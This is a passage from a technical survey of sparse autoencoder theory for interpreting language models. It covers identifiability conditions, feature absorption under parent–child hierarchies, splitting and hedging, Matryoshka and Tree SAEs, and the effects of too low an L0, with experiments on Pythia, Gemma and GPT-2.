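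They also give an example of a failure above the threshold. The true atoms are perpendicular, and only one is active at a time, at strength 1. A dictionary can replace atoms 1 and 2 with a single atom halfway between them and reconstruct each feature with an error of 0.71. A researcher who tolerates errors that large can't rule out the merged atom from the fit alone.

### A minimum near the true dictionary

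SAEs minimise a penalised loss and do not search for exact sparse codes, so results about the loss are closer to practice. *Sparse and spurious* analyses the squared error plus an L1 penalty, with an optimiser computing the best code for each input. Its main theorem assumes that

- for any atom and any $k$ others, the absolute inner products add up to at most 1/4, a bound on what is called cumulative coherence;
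- every set of $k$ features is equally likely to be active;
- the active strengths have random, uncorrelated signs, and none is too close to zero;
- the noise is small, and $\lambda$ is small but large enough to dominate the noise.

Under these and some further conditions on the sizes involved, the expected loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary. The loss on a finite sample also has one, with high probability, if the sample contains on the order of $dm^3$ activations in $d$ dimensions. Some training points can be outliers unrelated to the dictionary, as long as their total energy is limited.

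The result is only local, so there may be lower minima elsewhere, and training that starts from random atoms may never come close to this one. This minimum is also only near the true dictionary, and the theorem bounds the distance between them in proportion to $\lambda$. Without noise, $\lambda$ can shrink towards zero and the minimum approaches the true dictionary, but noise sets a lower bound on $\lambda$ and so limits the accuracy the theorem can guarantee.

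The atoms tilted in the earlier example with two perpendicular features because the assumption about signs did not hold. Those features were always positive, so tilting the atoms towards each other lowered the loss on inputs that contained both. If the signs were random, the same tilt would also raise the loss on inputs where the features had opposite signs, and the two effects would cancel to first order. For perpendicular atoms with random signs, *Sparse and spurious* shows that the expected loss has a local minimum exactly at the true dictionary.

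Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, derived a nearly exact condition for recovery, but only for noiseless data and dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. Their objective is the average L1 norm of codes that reconstruct the data perfectly. Suppose that two atoms have cosine similarity $\mu$, all other pairs are perpendicular, and each feature is active independently with probability $p$ and a normally distributed strength. The true dictionary is a local minimum if $|\mu| < 1 - p$, but not if $|\mu| > 1 - p$. The two atoms can therefore have a cosine similarity of almost 0.9 if features are active 10% of the time, but it must be below 0.5 if they are active half the time.

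Overlap does more damage when many pairs of atoms overlap. With ten atoms and exactly four active, the limit on $|\mu|$ is 0.67 if one pair overlaps and 0.33 if every pair does. Wu and Yu also simulated the case where every pair overlaps, starting the optimiser from the true dictionary, and errors appeared at about the predicted limit. Beyond that limit the true dictionary is not a local minimum, so better initialisation cannot help.

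### Correct atoms with wrong codes

The theorems about losses assume that an optimiser computes the codes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a simplified SAE, which encodes and decodes with the same weights and has no offset or sparsity penalty. The paper assumes that the true features are independent and equally likely to be active. If they are also extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive inner product, the true directions minimise the loss and the codes are exact. Nearly every nonzero activation then contains a single feature. The latent for that feature receives the correct strength, and the others receive zero or a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero.

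An SAE with the correct atoms can still compute the wrong codes when several features are active together. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, two features point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, so only their difference reaches the activation. The SAE gives them strengths of 0.2 and 0, an error the paper calls feature shrinking. A third feature, perpendicular to both, keeps its strength of 0.5, so the weakest true feature becomes the strongest latent. No encoder could avoid this error from the activation alone, because true strengths of 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation.

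The failure in their other example is partly due to the encoder. Three features lie in a plane at 120° to each other, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's code is $(0.3, 0, 0)$, so it misses two of the features. The true strengths are again unrecoverable, because the three directions sum to zero and adding the same amount to each strength leaves the activation unchanged. But the code $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ reconstructs the activation exactly, and an optimiser could find it. The single-pass encoder misses it because each latent's input includes interference from the other two features.

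The true directions are not always optimal when overlapping features form such regular shapes, although Cui and colleagues also state that they are, at any sparsity. For the three features at 120°, an SAE with four latents pointing north, east, south and west reconstructs every point in the plane exactly, whereas the true directions leave an error whenever two features are active. The claim that the solution is unique under extreme sparsity has an exception too. If four true features point along the compass directions, four latents rotated by 45° also achieve zero loss. This takes two active latents per feature instead of one, but the loss does not penalize the extra latent.

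In an experiment with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser. This supports the general conclusion that sparsity helps, even though the optimality theorem needs correcting.

### Agreement between runs

In a real network there is no list of true features to compare with, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* gives a testable definition of identifiability. An SAE is nearly identifiable if two instances, trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution, have both dictionaries and codes that agree to within small errors once the latents are reordered and their signs flipped where necessary.

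Encoders that share a dictionary can still produce different codes for the same input. The paper proves this with a dictionary that has two perpendicular atoms and two more in the same plane. If codes can be negative, either pair can represent any point in the plane, so an encoder can switch between pairs without changing the reconstruction. Two SAEs with the same atoms and the same loss could therefore have different active latents on the same text.

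The restricted isometry property would prevent this, but it covers every combination of atoms, including combinations that never occur. The paper's approximate version only requires the isometry inequality to hold for the atoms of all latents active on either of two independent inputs. If both SAEs satisfy this condition, reconstruct every input well enough and have sufficiently varied codes, their dictionaries and codes agree up to errors proportional to the reconstruction error. The paper strengthened its original assumption about varied codes after formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, revealed that the assumption was too weak.

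They then modified a TopK SAE in three steps. The first lets latents take negative values and keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value, so that one latent can replace two with opposite atoms. The second adds a penalty that pushes the atoms towards the approximate isometry condition. The third replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. The table compares pairs of SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$, trained on synthetic data from 4,096 random directions and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either, and atom similarity is the average absolute cosine after matching.

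| SAE | Synthetic: code overlap | Synthetic: atom similarity | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: atom similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| With negative values | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| With isometry penalty too | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| With five-step encoder too | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On synthetic data, the full modification produces almost perfect agreement between runs. Some of the gain arises because the synthetic features could be negative, while the baseline's plain TopK latents cannot. On Pythia, allowing negative values helps most. The isometry penalty lowers the overlap of the SAEs' own codes, but raises the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472 when a separate sparse-coding algorithm computes the codes. The five-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error of the four on Pythia but agrees less between runs than plain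 TopK does. The authors suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle to agreement on real activations.

### Why agreement is not truth

If a method reliably recovers all the true features, its runs must agree, since two dictionaries that are both close to the truth are close to each other. When two runs disagree about the complete set of features, at most one can be right. (If the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, two runs could each find true features and differ only in which ones they find.)

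A best-fitting dictionary can be unique and still be wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, can fail in this way. Suppose two independent features have equal variance and directions 60° apart. With enough data, every run returns the line halfway between the two directions and the line perpendicular to it. The result is reproducible, but each component is at least 30° from both features.

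Sparse methods can fail in the same way. In the earlier example with French contracts, every successful run would learn the single merged atom instead of the two correct ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* accordingly does not claim that its SAEs recover the process that generated the data.

Agreement is still worth measuring because it tests whether the training procedure has a definite estimand. Whether that estimand is the network's own set of features depends on the assumptions about the data.

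### How real activations compare with the conditions

The overlap conditions are far too strict for dictionaries of the usual size. In 768 dimensions, no set of 4,096 directions can meet the cumulative coherence bound in *Sparse and spurious* for more than seven active features, and the SAEs in the table use 40. Cui and colleagues require that no two directions have a positive inner product, which is stricter still because at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy it, or 1,536 here. Recovery is still possible when these conditions fail. Both also fail in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, yet their TopK SAE recovered nearly all of the features.

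The approximate isometry condition is more informative because it is measurable. For sets of latents that compete on the same input, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* computes the matrix of inner products between their atoms and reports the average squared deviation of its eigenvalues from 1. Perpendicular atoms would score 0, and 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. The TopK SAE on Pythia scored 0.183, so its competing atoms overlap more than random ones would. The isometry penalty reduced the score to 0.114. These scores describe only the learned atoms, and the overlap between true features remains unknown.

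Reconstruction error is a more serious obstacle. With 40 active latents and activations of length 1, the agreement theorem requires an error below about 0.007 on every input, even in the most favourable case. The mean squared errors on Pythia ranged from 0.148 to 0.179, or a typical error of about 0.4. The recovery theorems treat the unreconstructed part of an activation as noise, but in a real network it may contain features the dictionary has missed.

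The SAEs also train on less data than the theorems require. With 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, $dm^3$ is about 53 trillion, before any constant factor, whereas the Pythia SAEs were trained on 512 million activations. Wu and Yu's result requires only on the order of $m \log m$ samples, a few thousand for a square dictionary in 768 dimensions, but it assumes no noise or superposition. The true requirement for an SAE could be between these figures or outside them.

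Lubana and colleagues' measurements also suggest that it is doubtful that a fixed number of features is active on every token. The assumption of random signs conflicts with the usual SAE design, in which latents are never negative. If real features are also never negative, the cancellation that keeps the minimum at the true dictionary does not occur, and atoms can tilt towards other features that often occur alongside their own.

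The assumption most clearly at odds with language is that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge presumably never occurs without a more general feature for bridges. Every combination that contains the specific feature then contains the general one as well, which violates Garfinkle and Hillar's condition. Write $d_g$ and $d_s$ for the general and specific directions, and $z_g$ and $z_s$ for their strengths. For any number $a$,

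$$z_g d_g + z_s d_s = (z_g - a z_s)\,d_g + z_s\,(d_s + a d_g).$$

The right-hand side reconstructs the activation exactly with no more active latents than the left, and its strengths stay nonnegative as long as $z_g \ge a z_s$. Exact sparse reconstruction therefore cannot determine the direction of the specific feature, however much text we run through the network.

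## What is learned when features depend on one another?

When exact reconstruction is possible with more than one direction for a specific feature, the SAE loss determines the direction, because it also penalises how strongly the latents activate. However, the dictionary with the lowest loss is not the true one.

### A parent and its child

Let the general feature (the parent) and the specific feature (the child) have orthonormal directions $d_g$ and $d_s$, meaning that they are perpendicular and of length 1. Each feature has strength 1 when active, and the child is active only when the parent is. There is no noise or offset, so every activation is $0$, $d_g$ or $d_g + d_s$.

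With the true dictionary, an input that contains the child needs both latents at strength 1, so its code has an L1 norm of 2. A single atom, $(d_g + d_s)/\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs the same activation at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Replacing the child's atom with this one lowers the L1 penalty by $(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda \approx 0.59\lambda$ on every input that contains the child and leaves the penalty on other inputs unchanged.

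This is absorption, in which the parent's latent has the correct atom but does not fire when the child is present. The child's latent fires on the correct inputs, but its atom is 45° away from $d_s$.

No dictionary of any width has a lower loss. Because atoms have length 1, a reconstruction $\hat x = \hat D \hat z$ can't be longer than $\|\hat z\|_1$, so the loss on an activation $x$ is at least

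$$\min_{y}\; \|x - y\|_2^2 + \lambda \|y\|_2 ,$$

and the best $y$ points along $x$. The absorbed dictionary reaches this bound on every input, since it has one atom along each of the two nonzero activations. For $\lambda < 2$, any dictionary that reaches the bound must contain those same two atoms. The true dictionary doesn't, so it is strictly worse, and neither more data nor more latents can change that. The SAE's encoder is no obstacle either. A ReLU latent with weights along $d_g - d_s$ fires on $d_g$ and stays silent on $d_g + d_s$, as absorption requires.

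The child's atom rotates by the full 45° however small $\lambda$ is, because the child never appears alone and the rotation therefore adds no reconstruction error. In the earlier example with two independent features, the tilt was much smaller and shrank with $\lambda$. A penalty on the number of active latents also produces the full rotation, since the true code uses two latents and the absorbed code uses one. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ active latents for another feature.

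Absorption can also be partial. If feature strengths vary, the child's atom may take on only some of the parent's contribution. The parent's latent then still fires on those inputs, but too weakly.

### Features that sometimes occur apart

In most real hierarchies, the child sometimes appears without the parent. The absorbed dictionary reconstructs those inputs badly, because its only atom that contains any $d_s$ contains just as much $d_g$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the best code for every input, the absorbed dictionary still has a lower loss than the true one if the child appears alone in fewer than about 20% of its occurrences. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the limit is about 2%.

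How often the parent appears alone makes no difference to this comparison, so the correlation between two features is a poor guide to how they are learned. If a parent is active on half of all inputs and a child is active on 1%, always with the parent, their correlation is only 0.10, but absorption is complete. If two features are each active on 10% of inputs and both active on 7%, their correlation is 0.67, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ the best equal tilt of their atoms is only about 9°.

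Levine poses an open problem: determine when every minimiser of the L1 loss recovers the true directions and when it merges co-occurring ones, in terms of the sparsity, the sample size, the correlations between features and the coherence, which is the largest overlap between two directions. The parent–child example shows that low coherence is not enough to guarantee recovery. Its directions are perpendicular, its data are noiseless and unlimited, and at most two features are active at once, yet every minimiser merges the directions.

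### Absorption in language models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this phenomenon absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the rarer feature's atom became a mixture of the two directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

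They also proved that absorption lowers the loss for a family of SAEs that moves gradually from the true solution to the absorbed one. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof doesn't show that a global minimum absorbs, and that it doesn't fix the length of the atoms. The bound above removes both limitations for one parent and one child, but only when there is no offset.

To look for absorption in a real network, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect that letter from the activation at the word's token. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, and found that no latent performed as well as the probes. Letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be rarely wrong but miss many words, while those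 in SAEs with a high L0 tended to miss fewer words but be wrong more often.

One latent in layer 3 appeared to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. The parent–child calculation gives a low cosine when the child is much stronger than the parent, because the absorbing atom points along their sum.

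Switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the letter S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's atom before switching the latent off. So for this word, the model used the absorbed direction to spell. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples of the "starts with S" latent would see only words starting with S, with no hint that the latent misses some.

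Chanin and colleagues measured how common such cases are. They took words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's usual latents activated. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and its atom had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35. Rates rose with width and with sparsity.

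These rates could be too low, because the measure ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's role. They could also be too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds by inspection and, as Shi and colleagues point out, did not estimate false positives. The measure stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token. Spelling is also only one task, with an unusually clear hierarchy, so the rate for a concept such as deception could be quite different.

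### A condition on pairs of latents

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives absorption from a more general condition, which every pair of latents must satisfy at a local minimum of the L1 loss. Consider the inputs on which latent $i$ is silent. On these inputs, the activity of latent $j$, divided by its overall average, must cover a range that includes 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two atoms:

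$$\min_{\hat z_i = 0} \frac{\hat z_j}{\mathbb{E}[\hat z_j]} \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta_{ij} \;\le\; \max_{\hat z_i = 0} \frac{\hat z_j}{\mathbb{E}[\hat z_j]} .$$

Each inequality rules out a way to lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. For the right-hand one, let $M$ be the largest value of $\hat z_j$ on inputs where latent $i$ is silent, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number. Make three changes at once:

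- replace $\hat z_i$ with $\hat z_i - \varepsilon \hat z_j + \varepsilon M$, which stays nonnegative;
- replace the atom $\hat d_j$ with $\hat d_j + \varepsilon \hat d_i$;
- subtract $\varepsilon M \hat d_i$ from the offset.

The changes cancel in the reconstruction. The new atom for latent $j$ has length $1 + \varepsilon\cos\theta_{ij}$ to first order, so rescaling it to length 1 multiplies that latent's strength by the same factor. The total change in the average L1 norm is therefore

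$$\varepsilon\left[M - (1 - \cos\theta_{ij})\,\mathbb{E}[\hat z_j]\right].$$

At a local minimum this can't be negative, which gives the right-hand inequality. The opposite exchange gives the left-hand one.

In a strict hierarchy with parent $i$ and child $j$, the child is never active when the parent is inactive, so $M = 0$. Moving a little of the parent's direction into the child's atom then lowers the loss unless the two atoms are identical. An optimum therefore can't include a latent that fires only when another latent fires.

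The full condition applies to all latents at once. Each input on which latent $i$ is silent gives a point whose coordinates are the activities of the other latents, each divided by its average. The point with coordinates $1 - \cos\theta_{ij}$ must lie in the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. With only one other latent, the hull is an interval and the condition reduces to the two inequalities. In a strict hierarchy, the interval shrinks to the single point zero.

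Independent sparse features easily satisfy both inequalities. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs at a constant strength, its maximum is $1/p$ times its average. Since $1 - \cos\theta_{ij}$ is at most 2, such a feature satisfies the right-hand inequality at any angle if $p$ is at most one half. The left-hand inequality holds as long as both latents are inactive on some of the same inputs.

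Correlated features can pass too, if each still varies over its full range while the other is inactive. Mutually exclusive categories, such as mammal, fish and bird, pass if their atoms are perpendicular and some inputs belong to none of the categories. If at least half of all inputs belong to none, the categories pass whatever the angles between their atoms.

Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into categories of this kind. Suppose the parent is "dog" and the children are breeds. Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with a separate latent for each breed, and each breed's atom includes some of the general dog direction. Absorption keeps a "dog" latent, but it fires only on dogs that belong to none of the breeds. Either way, at most one of the latents fires on a given dog, which removes the hierarchy that made the dictionary unstable.

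The paper's example of splitting is a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE replaces it with latents for base64 digits, letters and encoded ASCII. An L1-trained dictionary would lack a separate, complete base64 latent whether or not the network had a general base64 feature, so the missing latent is not evidence about whether the network has one. Splitting also doesn't show that the network has the finer features. Makelov and colleagues, as reported by Shi and colleagues, generated data from just two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. They found that a random dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of penalties.

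### What the condition leaves open

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can pass without being at a minimum. The pairwise version is also easy to pass. It depends on the maximum, so one token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough. In the earlier example at $\lambda = 0.2$, the true atoms pass even if the parent is absent from only 1% of the child's occurrences, although the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss.

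The derivation also assumes plain dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, in which an optimiser chooses the codes. A ReLU encoder may be unable to make the exchange that lowers the loss, and TopK has no L1 penalty to lower. The condition uses the angles between learned atoms, which may differ from the angles between true features.

The paper tested an L1-trained SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using text similar to the SAE's training data. Among about 3,700 frequently active latents, which form about 14 million ordered pairs, no pair violated the condition. A check that included rarer latents, with 77 million pairs, also found no violations. This agrees with the theory, but a single token can keep a pair from violating the condition, so many almost strict hierarchies could still exist. Violations do appear when the SAE runs on text sufficiently unlike its training data, so the test can fail.

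### When the parent replaces its children

A large enough penalty can have the opposite effect, so that the general atom survives and the specific ones disappear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, which invites confusion. In their model, each child has a direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is common to the family and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to it and to each other. With $k$ children active, the activation is

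$$x = kv + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of active children. If the penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent, separate atoms for the children reconstruct $x$ exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single atom along $v$ costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single atom is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.33 for four. With one active child there is no threshold, and the separate atom is always preferred. That is probably the usual case in text, where a token that names a fruit names only one.

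The formula predicted the crossover to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings, but this agreement mostly checks the algebra, because the simulation compared the same two strategies. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs, the results came within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings.

They then tested families of words, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, in SAEs for Pythia-160M. For each family, they measured how much better the atoms matched the shared direction than they matched the children's directions. Families set aside for the test came out roughly in the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. Random groupings of words did not reproduce this. They had preregistered a different measure, but it turned out to depend mainly on family size. They chose the new measure separately for each layer, and settled on it before scoring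 the families they had set aside. The result supports the predicted order of families, but it doesn't locate a threshold in a real SAE.

### Building a hierarchy into the model

Since a standard SAE's model has no place for a hierarchy, an obvious remedy is to add one. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, arrange the latents in a fixed order and require the early ones to reconstruct the activation by themselves. For a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$, the loss is

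$$\sum_{i} \|x - \hat x_{m_i}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat x_{m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents, together with whatever limit on active latents the SAE uses.

The parent–child example shows why this helps. Let the sizes be 1 and 2, with the parent's latent first. If the parent's latent does not fire on an input that contains the child, the one-latent reconstruction misses the whole activation and the squared error is 2. If it fires, the error is 1. Absorption now adds 1 to the reconstruction error, which outweighs the $0.59\lambda$ it saves for any $\lambda$ below about 1.7.

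The true dictionary is still not the best one. The parent's latent must, by itself, reconstruct inputs containing the child as well as it can, so its atom tilts towards the child. With the parent active on 25% of inputs, the child on 5%, and no penalty on strengths, the best parent atom is about 7° from $d_g$, and the best child atom is perpendicular to that parent atom. Both latents fire on the correct inputs, so this is a large improvement on a 45° error and a parent latent that does not fire when it should. The remaining tilt is a mild case of hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features.

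The protection also depends on the sizes the researcher chooses. If the parent and child are both among the first $m_1$ latents, every term of the loss includes both of them, and absorption lowers the loss just as it does in an ordinary SAE. Using a Matryoshka SAE therefore assumes that the important hierarchies cross the boundaries set by those sizes.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise how Matryoshka SAEs perform with Gemma-2-2B on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. They had much less absorption and splitting than other designs, and competitive reconstruction. They also had fewer latents for combinations such as "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". But many latents remained redundant, different training runs still learned different latents, and the extra reconstructions meant that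 training required more computation. SAEBench evaluated each dictionary only once. Shi and colleagues describe an audit that recommends against using two of its other scores, but the audit did not examine the absorption score.

At high sparsity, protecting the general feature may also mean losing specific ones sooner. Zhang and colleagues use a heuristic argument to estimate that, once Matryoshka training has fixed an atom on the shared direction, the children's own contributions are worth including only if $\lambda < \alpha^2$. With two active children, this threshold is half the ordinary one.

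*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy in more directly. It arranges latents in layers and assigns each one either to a parent in an earlier layer or to the root of the tree. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent fires, so it can't fire in the parent's place. The loss also requires the early layers to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, it periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents with larger errors.

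Two latents can fire together without being parent and child. Cao and colleagues found a latent with no clear meaning that fired on 20% of tokens, and many specific latents fired only when it did. Another latent fired mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning". One of its apparent children was a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", which fired only where the time latent was weakly active. They therefore train a probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and also require both the parent's and the child's atoms to align with the probe's direction. The political latent fails this test as a child of the time latent, because the time latent's atom aligns poorly with the political latent's probe.

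At an L0 of 80, a four-layer Tree SAE matched or outperformed TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, absorption, the language model's loss and the share of false parent–child pairs. The last measure favours the Tree SAE because it uses Cao and colleagues' own definition of a pair, which they designed the Tree SAE to satisfy.

A better absorption score doesn't show that the network uses the hierarchy. Shi and colleagues make this point about Matryoshka SAEs, whose nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, and it also applies to trees. A tree can also have the wrong shape. The word "short" starts with S and is an adjective, so its latent should have at least two parents, but a Tree SAE allows only one. If the tree puts "short" under "adjective", the rule that a child can be active only when its parent is does nothing to keep the "starts with S" latent active on that word.

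## What is learned when the dictionary's size or sparsity is wrong?

Hierarchies among features can distort a dictionary even when it has as many latents as there are true features. When correlations are weaker, SAEs trained on synthetic data can learn every correlated feature correctly at the right size and sparsity, but they start to mix these features when they have too few latents or can use too few at once.

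### Too few active latents

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which treats every reasonably low L0 as equally valid. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) showed that a low L0 changes the atoms an SAE learns. If the SAE is limited to fewer latents than there are active features, atoms that mix features reconstruct the activations better than the true atoms do.

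Their smallest case has two features with perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, each of strength 1 when active. Only the first is active on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. With the true atoms, it must drop a feature whenever both are active. This costs a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.4. Suppose instead that the first atom points along $0.6d_1 + 0.4d_2$, about 34° from $d_1$. Inputs with only the first feature now have an error of 0.308, but those with both have an error of only 0.077, and the average falls to

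$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154 .$$

The second feature never appears alone here, so the two are a parent and child, and the absorbed dictionary would do better still, with no error at all. But mixing doesn't require a hierarchy. Let $P_1$ be the probability that only the first feature is active and $P_{12}$ the probability that both are. If the first atom tilts towards $d_2$ by an angle $\theta$ and the second stays at $d_2$, the average error is

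$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

As under the L1 penalty, tilting the features by a small angle $\theta$ lowers the loss in proportion to $\theta$ and raises it only in proportion to $\theta^2$, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum if the features ever occur together. If the features are independent and each is active on 10% of inputs, the best tilt is about 6°.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved the same for any number of perpendicular features, in a TopK SAE that encodes and decodes with the same weights and has no offsets. The result holds if the SAE sometimes uses one feature's latent while leaving out another active feature.

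The proof implies that atoms always tilt towards each other, but in the experiments the direction of the tilt depended on how the features were correlated. In one experiment, each of five features was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. At an L0 of 1.8, even when training started from the true dictionary, four of the atoms picked up some of the fifth feature's direction. This component was positive when those four features were positively correlated with the fifth, negative when negatively correlated, and absent when uncorrelated.

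The decoder's offset can explain the difference. Let $r_j$ be the part of feature $j$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. An offset that training can adjust makes $r_j$ average to zero. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $d_j$ to the atom of latent $i$ then changes the expected squared error by about

$$-2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat z_i, r_j).$$

The atom moves towards $d_j$ if latent $i$ tends to fire when feature $j$ is missing from the reconstruction, and away from $d_j$ if latent $i$ tends not to fire then. So with an offset, a low L0 corrupts atoms only through correlations. This limit offers little protection in language, where most features are likely to be correlated with at least one other.

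A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true atoms. A researcher comparing the two on a plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the true dictionary. Every latent was affected when L0 was too low. When it was too high, at 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct.

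The damage from a low L0 can also persist after L0 is raised. An SAE that moved gradually from an L0 of 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one that moved from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. These models have no known features to compare with, so they measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. This average rises when the same feature is mixed into many atoms, and in the synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0. In both language models, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers limited to a few latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, performed best at about the same L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

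This is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse for such classifiers, but weaker evidence that about 200 features are active on a typical token. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity measure was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so it could rule out a very low L0 but not identify the best one. In another layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no single correct value. JumpReLU SAEs performed better at a high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

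### Too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary is too narrow to represent every feature, its atoms absorb parts of the missing features and so don't represent the remaining ones correctly. They call this hedging. They trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The first was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second accompanied it.

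| Relation of second feature to first | Second active when first is | Second active when first is not | Learned atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | First feature only |
| Child | 20% | 0% | First feature plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | First plus some of the second, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | First minus some of the second |

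The covariance formula gives the right sign in each case. In the independent case, the offset included the second feature's direction with strength 0.2, which is that feature's average. In the parent–child case, the atom's component along the child was about a quarter of its component along the parent. This agrees with a direct calculation without an offset or penalty, in which the best single atom is 13° from the parent's direction and has a child-to-parent ratio of 0.24.

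Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas sparsity pressure causes absorption. A stronger L1 penalty reduces hedging only when mixing another feature into a latent makes the latent fire more often. This happens when the other feature is positively correlated and sometimes appears alone. It does not happen with a child feature, which never appears without its parent, or with a negative component, which can only make the latent fire less often. Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption.

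To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also trained the original SAE for just as long without the extra latents. If the old atoms contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, those parts should disappear from the old atoms. They therefore measured how far the old atoms moved within the space that the new atoms span, and subtracted the same quantity for random directions. Across SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, this measure was far higher in those with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, and it never reached zero.

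The measure may overstate hedging. Learned atoms tend to point in the directions along which activations vary most, so any movement of the old atoms, whatever its cause, could overlap more with the new atoms than with random directions. Splitting could also move an old atom by narrowing what its latent represents.

In one case that is easier to interpret, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new atom fires on "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to CSS and other files. This is the pattern expected from hedging between a parent and child feature.

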